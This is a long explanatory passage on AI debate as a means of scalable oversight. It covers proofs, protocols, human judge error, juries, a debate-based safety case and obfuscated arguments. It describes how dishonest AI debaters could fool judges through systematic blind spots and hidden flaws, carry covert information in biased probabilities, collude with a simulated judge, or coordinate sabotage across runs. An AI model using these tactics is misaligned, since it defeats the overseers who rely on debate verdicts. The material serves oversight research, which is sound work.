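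Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by having the debaters generate each answer at random together. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. She and Bob each choose a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers, keep the fractional part, and record a yes if it is no larger than Alice's probability. As long as one of them picks at random, the other cannot bias the outcome. The judge puts the question to people only if Bob stops the debate to challenge Alice's probability, which he can do at any step. Alice then wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her probability.

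Small errors in these probabilities could still add up over a million steps, so the theorem needs a condition on the plan. Let O′ be any other oracle, for example a slightly different group of reviewers. The plan is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every such O′ and every original question x,

|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K × max |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|,

where 1 means yes and the maximum runs over all questions z that the person might get. In words, if no single answer's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K points. A plan that consists of one question has a K of about 1.

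Many natural plans are much less stable. Suppose a plan declares a program safe only if reviewers pass all 1,000 of its parts. If they pass each part with probability 99.97%, the program passes 74% of the time, but at 99.87% it passes only 27% of the time. A drop of 0.1 percentage points in the probability for each part lowers the program's chance of passing by 47 points, so K is at least 468.

In the theorem, the number of human answers grows with K² and doesn't depend on T. K can be as large as T, so the method saves work only when K is well below the square root of T.

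### Twenty million answers for one step

The proof also gives the number of answers the judge collects about a disputed step:

r = 192 × d² × ln 100, where d is 150K rounded up.

With K = 1, d is 150 and r is about 19.9 million answers. For the plan with 1,000 parts, r is more than four trillion.

These figures follow from the precision the proof requires. The judge rejects Alice's probability if it differs from the measured share by 1/600 or more, so she loses if she says 75% and the measured share is 74%. To apply that rule reliably, the judge needs an estimate within 1/1,200 of the true share 98% of the time. The proof uses a convenient but loose statistical bound to find the sample size. Hoeffding's inequality, another standard bound, gives the same guarantee with about 3.3 million answers. Even a near-exact calculation gives around 1.5 million when three-quarters of people say yes.

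The figure of 19.9 million is large enough for the proof to work, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not try to find the smallest such number, so it should not be read as a forecast of what debate would require. If people answer a question unanimously, one answer is enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof in Lean with different constants, and they advise readers to trust those instead. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the description published with the code, Lean has checked that the protocol is correct and how many oracle queries each side makes.

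Still, a fixed number of human answers can be very large. The honest side is also guaranteed to win only 60% of the time, and raising that to 99% would take a majority vote over roughly 130 debates. The honest debaters have to predict human answers just as precisely. For a transcript of 1,048,576 steps, each of them simulates a person about 80 million times per step in the proof. The theorem shows that human work need not grow with the length of the computation. Showing that the amount of work is practical would require a protocol that tolerates much rougher estimates, or evidence that disputed questions get nearly unanimous answers.

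A looser tolerance has its own drawback, because a debater can exploit it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a debater that biases its stated probabilities by amounts too small to make it lose the debate. The pattern of biases can carry information unrelated to the question, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The verdict is still correct, but the theorem doesn't limit what else the judge learns from the transcript.

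### How much the judge has to read

The human judge also spends time reading. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read to decide a debate correctly.

The upper bound on how many bits the judge must read comes from describing the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate where she made a mistake. If the circuit has 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means, one bit for Alice's output there and two for its inputs, for a total of 23. In general, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates.

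The lower bound on how many bits the judge must read comes from counting the positions the judge could read. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the bits already read, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates. If the answer can depend on any of the n bits in the original problem, the judge must be able to reach all n, and so must read at least log₂(n) bits. Letting the judge choose positions at random lowers this bound by at most three bits.

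Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the two bounds to show that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a fixed advice string for each input length. For a problem with a million bits of input, they give a minimum of about 20 bits. The upper bound depends on how complicated the judge's checking is. If the checking takes a circuit of n³ gates, the upper bound is still only 63 bits.

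Both bounds count bits but don't measure how hard those bits are to judge. In the circuit, the judge only decides whether one gate combined two bits correctly, which a child could do with a list of the rules. The question "Is this experiment relevant to the next AI system?" may be only a few hundred bits long but take an expert a week to answer. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. This framework leaves open how many questions about human values a debate would need.

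### Arguments that tolerate some errors

Debaters with limited computing power face another problem when the argument is a large tree. If every claim rests on 99 smaller claims and the tree is five levels deep, it has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom, too many for Bob to check. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026), Li, Xun and colleagues give a protocol in which he can search the tree at random.

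Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice names 66 that she says do. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, and in that case he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false claim. Alice then has to defend that claim with a new set of smaller claims, and the process repeats until they reach a claim that a person judges directly.

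The general measure is called fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Bob can calculate how to pick claims so that his chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ at each level. In the example ρ is 4, so over five levels each attempt has at least a 1 in 4⁵ (1,024) chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom. About 4,700 attempts would catch a false argument 99% of the time, far fewer than 9.5 billion.

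Suppose instead that Alice says 50 of the 99 papers support her. One mistake would overturn the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses, even if exactly 50 papers do support her. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, since an argument that depends on fuzzy judgments shouldn't fail when one of them changes. But it excludes a common kind of safety argument. If a program is safe only when each of its 100 parts is safe, one unsafe part overturns the conclusion, so ρ is 100 and checking parts at random is no faster than checking them all.

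Within these limits, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other debater does. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives a protocol for the same class of problems but guarantees correct results only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that a protocol that treats human judgment as a black box needs at least ρ^d queries, up to a constant factor, to find a false claim over d levels. Doing better would require an assumption about how people judge, for instance that their answers to related questions follow a pattern.

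### One AI system that the judge can rewind

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses only one AI system. It argues that debate's assumption of two equally capable systems, one of them truthful, may not be realistic. Older theorems let a weak checker verify the work of a single powerful system, but they rely on seeing how every part of the computation works, so they fail when it contains a black box, such as a person. The usual workaround is to consider only robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the black box's answers change.

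*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to reduce how much people have to check. The AI system first commits to a list of the answers that people would give to all the questions in the plan. It then proves mathematically that the claimed result follows from the list. If changing 1% of the answers cannot alter the result, the result can be false only if more than 1% of the list is wrong. The judge can then put about 460 random questions from the list to people and, if the result is false, have a 99% chance of catching an error.

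This works only if the model cannot change its list after the judge reveals what it will check. The judge saves the model's state once the list is fixed, asks about one entry, and restores that state before asking about the next, so the model has no record of earlier questions. The guarantee fails if the model can store information anywhere the judge doesn't reset.

Having the judge draw questions at random helps with the accuracy condition, because debaters can't steer the person towards questions that people misjudge. A dishonest system could still influence which questions are on the list, because a false answer early in the plan can change later questions.

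Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on a small image task. Each question to the oracle was which handwritten digit an image showed, given only six of its pixels. The computations contained between 256 and about 67 million such questions, and the judge typically needed answers to about 76 of them. After some one-off preparation, checking the largest computation took an eighth as long as running it in full.

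The oracle in this experiment was an image classifier, so no person judged anything. The classifier answered instantly, and its answers counted as correct even when it misread the digit. The probability of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. With 76 random checks, that is possible only if roughly 30% of the answers must be wrong to produce a false result, which suggests that the computations were unusually robust. The experiment shows that the method saves work when its conditions hold, but it didn't test whether any real task for human judges meets them.

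### What the theorems take as given

Someone applying doubly efficient debate to the office program from the earlier sections would first need a plan made up of questions a person can answer, with a transcript that a patient person could check from beginning to end. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that very powerful systems may do computations that have no such transcript. The malware classifier that works from millions of small statistical associations probably does this kind of computation.

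The plan also has to be the right one. A plan that checks each part of the program separately will miss the password leak through the log file. Bob cannot win by pointing this out if the plan is fixed in advance, because every step in the transcript is correct. If Alice has to justify her plan, Bob can attack the justification, but the person may then have to decide whether the plan covers every way a password could leak. That single question may be as hard as the original problem.

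Finally, the person's answers have to be right. In the theorems they are right by definition, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong on some questions. If reviewers always judge the updater's handling of unsigned files harmless, Bob loses the debate even though he has found the flaw.

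## What follows when the person is sometimes wrong

Some human mistakes on small questions are random, as when a tired reviewer misses a line they would have caught an hour earlier. Others are systematic, as when a reviewer always judges the updater's handling of unsigned files to be harmless. Asking again can correct random errors but not systematic ones.

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, including limited attention, biased judgment and lack of expertise. Limited attention probably causes mostly slips. Bias and lack of expertise are more likely to cause systematic errors, because people with the same training tend to misunderstand the same things.

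### How errors add up

Suppose an answer is right only if every leaf judgment is right, and the person gets each leaf wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. With 100 leaves, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 leaves it is about 0.004%.

These figures are less serious than they look, because developers can check the false alarms with few extra reviews. Suppose the office program is safe only if all of its 1,000 parts are safe. If it is safe, reviewers will almost certainly raise a false alarm about some part, but if one part is unsafe, its reviewer still catches it 99% of the time. Developers can send each flagged part to a second reviewer, send it to a third if the second also flags it, and reject the program only if all three flag the same part. The chance of rejecting a safe program then falls to about 0.1%, while the chance of catching the unsafe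 part stays at about 97%. This takes about ten extra reviews.

A majority vote works when errors in both directions matter. If five independent judges each err 10% of the time, their majority errs about 0.9% of the time. If each errs 1% of the time, the majority errs about once in 100,000 questions, and an answer that needs 1,000 correct leaves is right 99% of the time. The number of judges per leaf only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of leaves, so random error is not a major obstacle to solving larger problems.

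Voting doesn't help if all the judges make the same mistakes. If they all get the same tenth of the questions wrong, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, whether there are five judges or five thousand. Voting can even increase the error rate. On a question that 60% of people get wrong, a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

Most real groups lie somewhere in between. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula that applies equally to people. If K judges each err with probability p, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the vote is proportional to

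p(1 − p) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

The K judges are therefore equivalent to K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of ρ = 0.3, five judges are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones and a hundred to 3.3, and adding more would barely raise that number.

Testing judges one at a time doesn't reveal which kind of error they make, because their accuracy is 90% either way. Asking several people the same question reveals random error, because they will sometimes disagree. Agreement is harder to interpret, because everyone may be making the same mistake. In doubly efficient debate, one human answer is enough when people answer unanimously, so the questions that need the fewest human answers include all those that everybody gets wrong.

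*Can we trust the judge?*, an independent essay, proposes modelling human judges with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. For example, a reviewer might flag 90% of flawed parts and 10% of sound ones. An equally able reviewer who is more reluctant to complain would flag about 71% and 2%. Developers can correct that reluctance by asking reviewers to complain on weaker grounds, but they can't correct an inability to see the flaw. These percentages are also averages over a set of questions, and the question a judge gets in a debate isn't an average one.

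### When a debater picks the question

The judge of a debate decides only one leaf of the argument, so errors don't accumulate. If the judge errs at random on 1% of leaf questions, the verdict is wrong about 1% of the time, whether the full argument has a hundred leaves or a hundred million.

Systematic errors are more dangerous in debate than in plain decomposition, because the debaters influence which leaf the judge sees. In the prime-counting debate, Alice claimed one prime too many, and she can choose which number to miscount as prime. Suppose she picks 91, which many people mistake for a prime. Bob follows the error from half to half until the judge is looking at 91. If the judge makes the same mistake, Alice wins with a false total, even though the judge would have been right about nearly every other number she could have chosen.

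The errors that matter in debate are those the judge still makes after hearing the opponent's best warning. Bob can avoid losing by telling the judge to divide 91 by 7, because the correct answer has a short proof that anyone can check. But if reviewers misjudge the updater because they all misunderstand how signatures work, they may misjudge Bob's explanation of signatures too.

If people systematically misjudge 1% of leaf questions, an argument with 1,000 leaves will contain about ten that they misjudge. The chance that it contains none is again about 0.004%. Some of these mistakes won't help a liar, because they don't favour the false answer. But a judge who is right about 99% of randomly chosen questions could still be fooled in most debates by a debater who knows which questions the judge gets wrong. A dishonest Bob can also exploit these mistakes, by challenging a true step that people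 tend to reject.

Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, proposed measuring a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. By this measure, a judge's ability to reject 99 out of 100 false answers doesn't help if the remaining one is the most persuasive answer. Debaters can find that answer without knowing any psychology, because training reinforces whatever wins. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a report on training with a model as judge, convincing the judge is often easier than solving the task.

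### Letting one debater overrule the person

In 2025 Geoffrey Irving proposed a way for debate to tolerate systematic errors without anyone knowing where they are. The usual theory assumes that the full procedure, which debate only speeds up, would be safe to follow. If the person is systematically wrong somewhere, the procedure itself has to ask different questions that get around the mistake, which Irving considers a lot to ask. He starts from a procedure that would be safe if the person made no errors, or only random ones, and adds protection in these steps:

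1. Choose a probability distribution μ over the questions that someone might put to the person. Assume that the person is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ.
2. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions as ones he rejects.
3. When the debate needs the person's answer to a marked question, Bob may replace it with any answer he likes.
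4. Bob's rule may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions, measured by μ.

If the assumption is true, an honest Bob can mark exactly the questions that people get wrong and supply the right answers. Alice then gains nothing by steering towards them. A dishonest Bob can use the same power to overwrite correct answers and attack a true statement. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, the game has an equilibrium in which Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone.)

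For example, suppose there are 1,000 possible leaf questions, μ weights them equally, and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. If Alice's claim needs all 1,000 answers to favour her, Bob can win by overwriting one. But she could build her case from 40 supporting points, each of which holds if most of 25 different questions favour it. If all the true answers favour her, Bob would have to overwrite 13 answers to defeat a single point, and he can overwrite only ten. Asking 25 people the same question would not help her, because Bob can overwrite the answer no matter how many people gave it.

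So the protection works only for claims with a lot of separate support, much like the robust computations that let Guan and colleagues' judge check a random sample. Many true claims don't have that support. If one line of code is the only evidence that the program leaks passwords, an argument that it does depends on people reading that line correctly.

Bob's rule also has to cover every possible question, which makes it far too large to write down. Irving would avoid writing it down by saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Whenever the debate reaches a question for the person, the judge asks Cliff whether he rejects it, then restores him to his saved state so that his answers stay consistent. The judge can also check whether Cliff rejects too many questions by drawing some from μ, which requires no human answers.

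But Cliff may have to work out a lot in advance, since the errors could be anywhere in the argument. Irving suggests that Cliff could make his choices gradually as the debate moves down the tree. Irving doesn't know how to arrange this, because the same question can appear in different branches, making it hard to divide the allowance among them. He is also unsure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, since Bob could then protect only against sets of errors that he can describe efficiently.

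### Ordinary questions and the ones debates produce

The proposal doesn't settle whether μ should describe the questions that people normally receive or the ones that reach them at the end of debates between well-trained debaters. Irving expects these to be very different. Trained debaters might ask strange questions that rarely come up otherwise, and most of these could fall within the small fraction of ordinary questions that people get wrong. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then give no assurance that the debates are safe.

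Suppose reviewers misjudge 1% of ordinary questions about code, but 60% of debates end on one of the misjudged questions. If Bob is allowed to reject 1% of the questions that debates produce, he can correct only one error in 60. If he is instead allowed to reject 1% of ordinary questions, he can correct every error, but he may also be able to overwrite every correct answer that Alice needs.

A reader of the proposal raised this last problem with an example from computer science. In the example, an oracle that can tell whether any program will eventually stop takes the person's place, and μ spreads its weight evenly over all programs. Alice wants to establish that one program stops. Questions about that program are a tiny fraction of all the questions, so Bob can overwrite the answers to all of them, and Alice loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. The reader wasn't sure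 how well this applied to human judges, but it seems to apply to the office program, since questions about one company's updater make up much less than 1% of what programmers normally get asked.

Developers can observe the questions that debates produce by running the trained debaters, but they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. In both cases the bound on human error remains an assumption, and another objection was that nobody could check it by experiment. For many of the questions developers want to ask people, there is no source of correct answers to compare with.

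Irving gave two replies. In some cases people can get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on a team of experts with plenty of time, and developers who know μ can use those answers to estimate ε. The estimate includes only the errors that the extra effort corrects. If reviewers disagree with the experts on 3% of questions, and both groups make the same mistake on another 2%, the estimate will be 3% when the true rate is 5%.

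His other reply was to have developers raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, such as safety research, and then lower it a little. This gives as much protection as the task allows, but does not show that the protection is enough. Irving said the option "isn't amazing", though he expects developers to have to set a number of safety parameters this way.

### Juries

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call for solutions to judge hacking. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, summarise the paper's argument that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a jury of different kinds of judges might reduce that risk.

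A jury can help even if its members are no more accurate than a single judge, as long as they are wrong about different questions. Suppose that each judge always misjudges a fixed 1% of leaf questions, and that which questions one judge gets wrong is independent of which ones the others do. With one judge, an argument of 1,000 leaves almost certainly contains a question that a dishonest debater could exploit. With a jury of five, the debater needs a question that at least three of them misjudge, and the chance that the argument contains one is about 1%. An argument of a million leaves would probably contain about ten such questions, but with a jury of nine, the chance that it contains even one question that at least five misjudge is again about 1%.

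This all assumes that the judges' blind spots are unrelated. If the judges learned to program from the same textbooks, three of them may misread the same line for the same reason, and a larger jury will not help. Voudouris, Witte and Akata predict this failure, and Carro and colleagues report it in juries made up of copies of one AI model. Recruiting people of different ages or from different countries would add some diversity, but it might not help with a mistake that nearly every programmer makes.

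The paper also leaves open questions about jury design, including how to use jurors' confidence, diversity and deliberation, and how to mix people with AI systems. Giving confident jurors more weight helps if the people who see through a trick are surer of themselves than the people it fools, but a skilled debater could try to make the fooled jurors more confident. In Carro and colleagues' experiment with human judges, weighting votes by confidence gave the highest accuracy, though the debaters argued for fixed positions and couldn't search for the claims on which the jury was weakest. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider that kind of worst case crucial. Deliberation lets a juror who has noticed the trick explain it to the others, but it also lets one juror's mistake spread, and the votes are then no longer independent.

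Even a unanimous verdict can be a bad sign. *When consensus acquits*, a study of collective verdicts, notes that the standard theory of juries assumes that judges form their opinions independently, given the facts. Each further vote to convict then makes guilt more likely. This no longer holds if something can sway all the judges at once. The study's example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant whom every judge had voted to convict.

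The same reasoning can apply to debate. Suppose that nine jurors each judge claims correctly 80% of the time, that half of the claims are false, and that one false claim in 20 comes with an argument that convinces every juror. A claim the jury accepts unanimously then has only a 73% chance of being true, while one it accepts by eight votes to one has a chance above 99.9%. Developers could therefore distrust unanimous verdicts, but debaters trained under that rule would have reason to leave one juror unconvinced.

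### Checks that the person may carry out wrongly

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* includes human error in its theory from the start. In its model, one AI system makes a claim, and a person asks the system for details and checks them one at a time. No second system argues the other side. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it after enough checks pass.

The guarantee needs two bounds for each round. One is q, the highest probability that a check lets a false claim pass when the person carries it out correctly. The other is c, the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. Together they limit the chance that a false claim passes the check as the person actually performs it:

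q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

Each passed check multiplies a running score by 1/q̄, and the person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ. With δ at 5%, the score must reach 20, and the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most 5%, whatever strategy the AI system follows. A true claim can still fail if the person makes a mistake or the system gives an inadequate answer. If a is the lowest probability of an adequate answer in each round, an honest system will get a true claim accepted with probability at least (a × c)ⁿ, provided n passed checks are enough and the person has time for them. Requiring more checks therefore protects against false claims but also makes true claims more likely to fail.

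This trade-off can be severe. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, and the organiser checks one at random in each round. If a single requirement fails, each round has a 1 in 100 chance of checking it, so q is 0.99. With an organiser who checks correctly 99% of the time, it takes 302 rounds to get the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. But the theorem then guarantees only about a 5% chance of accepting a good one. Checking each requirement once would be better, but the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule would still be only 37%.

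Checks that catch more errors do much better. In one worked example, a person checks the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) by either repeating the whole multiplication or running five quick random tests. A wrong product passes each test at most half the time. Both methods get the same total effort, and the targets are to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a right one at least 90% of the time.

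| Method | Chance that the person carries out each check correctly | Upper limit for accepting a wrong product | Lower limit for accepting a right product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole multiplication | 93.8% | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random tests | 99.1% | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five tests meet both targets, but this result depends on assumed figures for how much attention each method demands from a person. If repeating the multiplication demanded half as much attention as assumed, it would also meet both targets, with limits of 3.4% for a wrong product and 96.6% for a right one. The simulations accompanying the theory used a second AI model in place of the person, so they don't provide figures for humans.

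The theorems don't require errors in different rounds to be independent, but c has to hold for every answer the AI system might give, at any point in the dialogue. If people always get a certain kind of check wrong, and the system can steer them to it, then c is zero for that check and passing it is no evidence that the answer is right. As a partial defence, the person in the model ignores the dialogue with a fixed probability and draws a check at random from a list written beforehand. In the remaining rounds, the person can follow up whatever looks suspicious. Only the random draws count towards the guarantee, so the system can't weaken it by steering the dialogue, but people still have to be able to carry out every check on the list.

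### Where human error sits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. The argument rests on four main claims: that the agent has learned in training to play the debate game well, that playing well means giving correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases, that this stays true during use, and that the remaining errors are tolerable in that setting.

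In their safety case for debate, Buhl and colleagues address human error under the claim that playing debate well means being correct. They compare the agent's answers with those of an imaginary procedure that explores every argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge decide each line of argument. The safety case requires this procedure to give mostly true answers, so its judges have to be competent. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, but they need limits on how far human judgment departs systematically from the truth and how far the simulated judge departs from the human one.

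Buhl and colleagues suggest testing people in trial debates on subjects like mathematics, where the right answers are known. They note that this evidence could be undermined because people who judge mathematics well may not judge research plans well, people may have biases that nobody has thought to test for, and nobody knows how low the systematic error rate has to be. The simulated judge might also deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the agent. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

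One proposed remedy is to let debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. If reviewers can't be trusted on questions about unsigned files, Bob could block those questions. This avoids a wrong verdict, but someone still has to find out whether the updater is safe.

A debater can also break composition by changing what a word means partway through an argument. Alice might use "secure" to mean "encrypted" in one part and "never leaves the computer" in another. Judges who see one part at a time could approve both, and she could then conclude that encrypted passwords never leave the computer. Cross-examination can expose the switch, but Buhl and colleagues' example, the prover-estimator protocol, does not.

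The last of the four claims, that the setting can tolerate some errors, depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, one of them is bad on average, and sabotaging a research paper takes ten bad actions in the same run. If the bad actions occurred at random, about one run in nine million would contain ten or more. But an agent that knew which errors its judges would miss could behave perfectly for nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth, with the same average. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every remaining error does as much harm as it can, and that the errors may be coordinated. They would reset the data centre after each run so that the agent couldn't spread its sabotage over several runs.

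## Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

A debate can reach the wrong verdict even when the judge makes no mistakes. The judge sees only one path through a large argument and relies on the debaters to steer that path toward any flaw. In 2019 and 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues had people play the AI debaters and found out how this can fail.

### Debates between people about physics

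In *Writeup*, an account of the 2019 work at OpenAI, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to hiring a physicist. If an employer who knows no physics pays for answers that look good, the physicist can get away with lazy and wrong ones. Rules that get honest answers out of a human expert might also work on an AI system. The team therefore had two people who understood a physics problem debate it in front of a judge who didn't. One argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a wrong one.

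They settled on questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, whose puzzles take careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is what happens to the water level when it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight.)

The first debates were free-form. The debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, and workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, judged the transcripts. The workers tended to rush. The team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably. The team then set a goal for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. They stopped making statistical comparisons and instead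 looked for failures, and they changed the rules whenever they understood one.

Debates often failed because the dishonest debater evaded questions. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater stalled by pretending not to understand, then asked a new question of his own. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered. Dishonest debaters could also frame a problem misleadingly and then make only true statements within that framing.

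The team replaced free text with rounds. Each debater backs their answer with two to four short claims and objects to the other's claims. Whoever receives an objection concedes or challenges it, and the next round is about one of the challenged objections. The debate narrows this way until the last round, where the judge's decision settles the whole debate.

A judge who knows no physics can only guess which objection to pursue, but the debaters know which of their objections are real. A later rule let a debater choose the objection in exchange for a small part of their score. Barnes explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that an honest debater who keeps giving up points will reach the flaw and win the points back, while a dishonest one will keep losing points without finding anything.

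In the 2020 debates, workers from another online service, Positly, often judged carelessly. The team then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly. They also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them.

### Questioning a debater's earlier self

Splitting a debate into rounds made it easier for debaters to shift definitions. In a debate about an iceberg, one debater sometimes used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone and sometimes to mean the ice with its air bubble.

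For example, suppose Alice claims there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says three lie between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. If Bob challenges her on the lower range, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he challenges her on the upper range, she lists 5 and 7. Each list is correct if "between" includes the endpoints, but together they count 5 twice, and the judge hears only one of them.

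Cross-examination prevents this. The system saves a copy of Alice when she makes her claims, and Bob can question that copy later. He asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy was saved before the debate moved on to examine a particular claim, so it can't pick the answer that suits that claim. If it answers no, Bob challenges the claim that the upper range holds two primes. If it answers yes, he asks about the lower range and can show that Alice counted 5 twice. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. The 2019 rules let a debater repeat a question about ten times and quote whichever answer they liked.

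Since nobody can save a copy of a person, one substitute was to have a teammate answer for the debater after reading the debate only up to the disputed statement. This encouraged debaters to write clear notes about what they meant.

### One wrong step among many

All these rules help an honest debater who knows where the opponent's argument goes wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a problem the rules didn't fix, which they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can make a long argument that both debaters know is flawed, though neither knows where the flaw is.

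Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A widely used form of encryption relies on nobody being able to find the prime factors of numbers like this one. But quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. Bob, who is honest, says it does, because it fails such a test, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. Alice says it has none. She picks a number X and makes two claims, that there is no factor below X and that there is no factor above X.

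At least one of Alice's claims is false, but Bob can't tell which, because she chose X so that a factor seemed about equally likely on either side. If he could always tell, he could factor the number. He can only reply that one of the claims must be wrong, and Alice can give the same reply to his proof.

If they kept dividing the range, they would end with claims that a particular number doesn't divide RSA-2048. The person can check any of these claims correctly in a moment with a computer, and the answers together would settle the matter. All the claims about numbers between 1 and RSA-2048 are true except the two about its prime factors. Alice still wins, because Bob has almost no chance of steering the debate to one of those two. In the halving method described earlier, Bob could find the error because he had done the whole count himself.

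Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. Bob could probably persuade a judge that checking a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so if Alice can't find a mistake in his proof, there probably isn't one. They worry about physics, where they could find no such difference between honest and obfuscated arguments. They drew up trees of claims for wrong answers to problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In one tree, the wrong answer "It speeds up" follows if the answers to two smaller questions are both yes, and each yes rests on further questions. At the early branches, a debater who knows that the answer is wrong still can't tell which half contains the mistake, and there seems to be no easy way to find it without reading every claim. A reader of their post noticed that in the ball example, the honest debater had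 spread their doubts evenly, like someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

| | Honest argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | True | False |
| What the opponent tells the judge | There is a flaw somewhere, but I can't find it | There is a flaw somewhere, but I can't find it |
| Result when the judge checks a step | Always correct | Almost always correct |

Honest arguments in physics were no shorter or more robust than dishonest ones. One honest argument tree had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. On the bottom-level claim they disagreed about most, the debaters gave probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. That gap is enough to decide the debate, because an argument that needs all 30 claims to hold, each with an independent 4% chance of being wrong, succeeds only 29% of the time. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be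 at least 99% sure of a claim in a subject they didn't know, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to ask.

### How to build an argument like this

Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can build such an argument. The debater looks for a subclaim that would be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must sound like something an honest expert would say and be strong enough to support the answer. The debater argues for the subclaim, argues that it implies the answer, and then repeats the process for each of those two arguments.

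Formal logic shows why this hides the mistake. Write P ⇒ Q for "if P, then Q", which is false only when P is true and Q is false. To defend a false claim F, Alice takes any statement A whose truth neither debater knows, and claims both A and A ⇒ F. Exactly one of the two is false. She then takes two more unknown statements, B and C, and uses them to split each claim again. That gives four claims, and again exactly one is false:

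| What is the case | The false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false, B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true, C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true, C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If A, B and C are independent and equally likely to be true or false, each of the four claims has a 25% chance of being the false one. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, one of which is false, and Alice knows no better than Bob which one it is.

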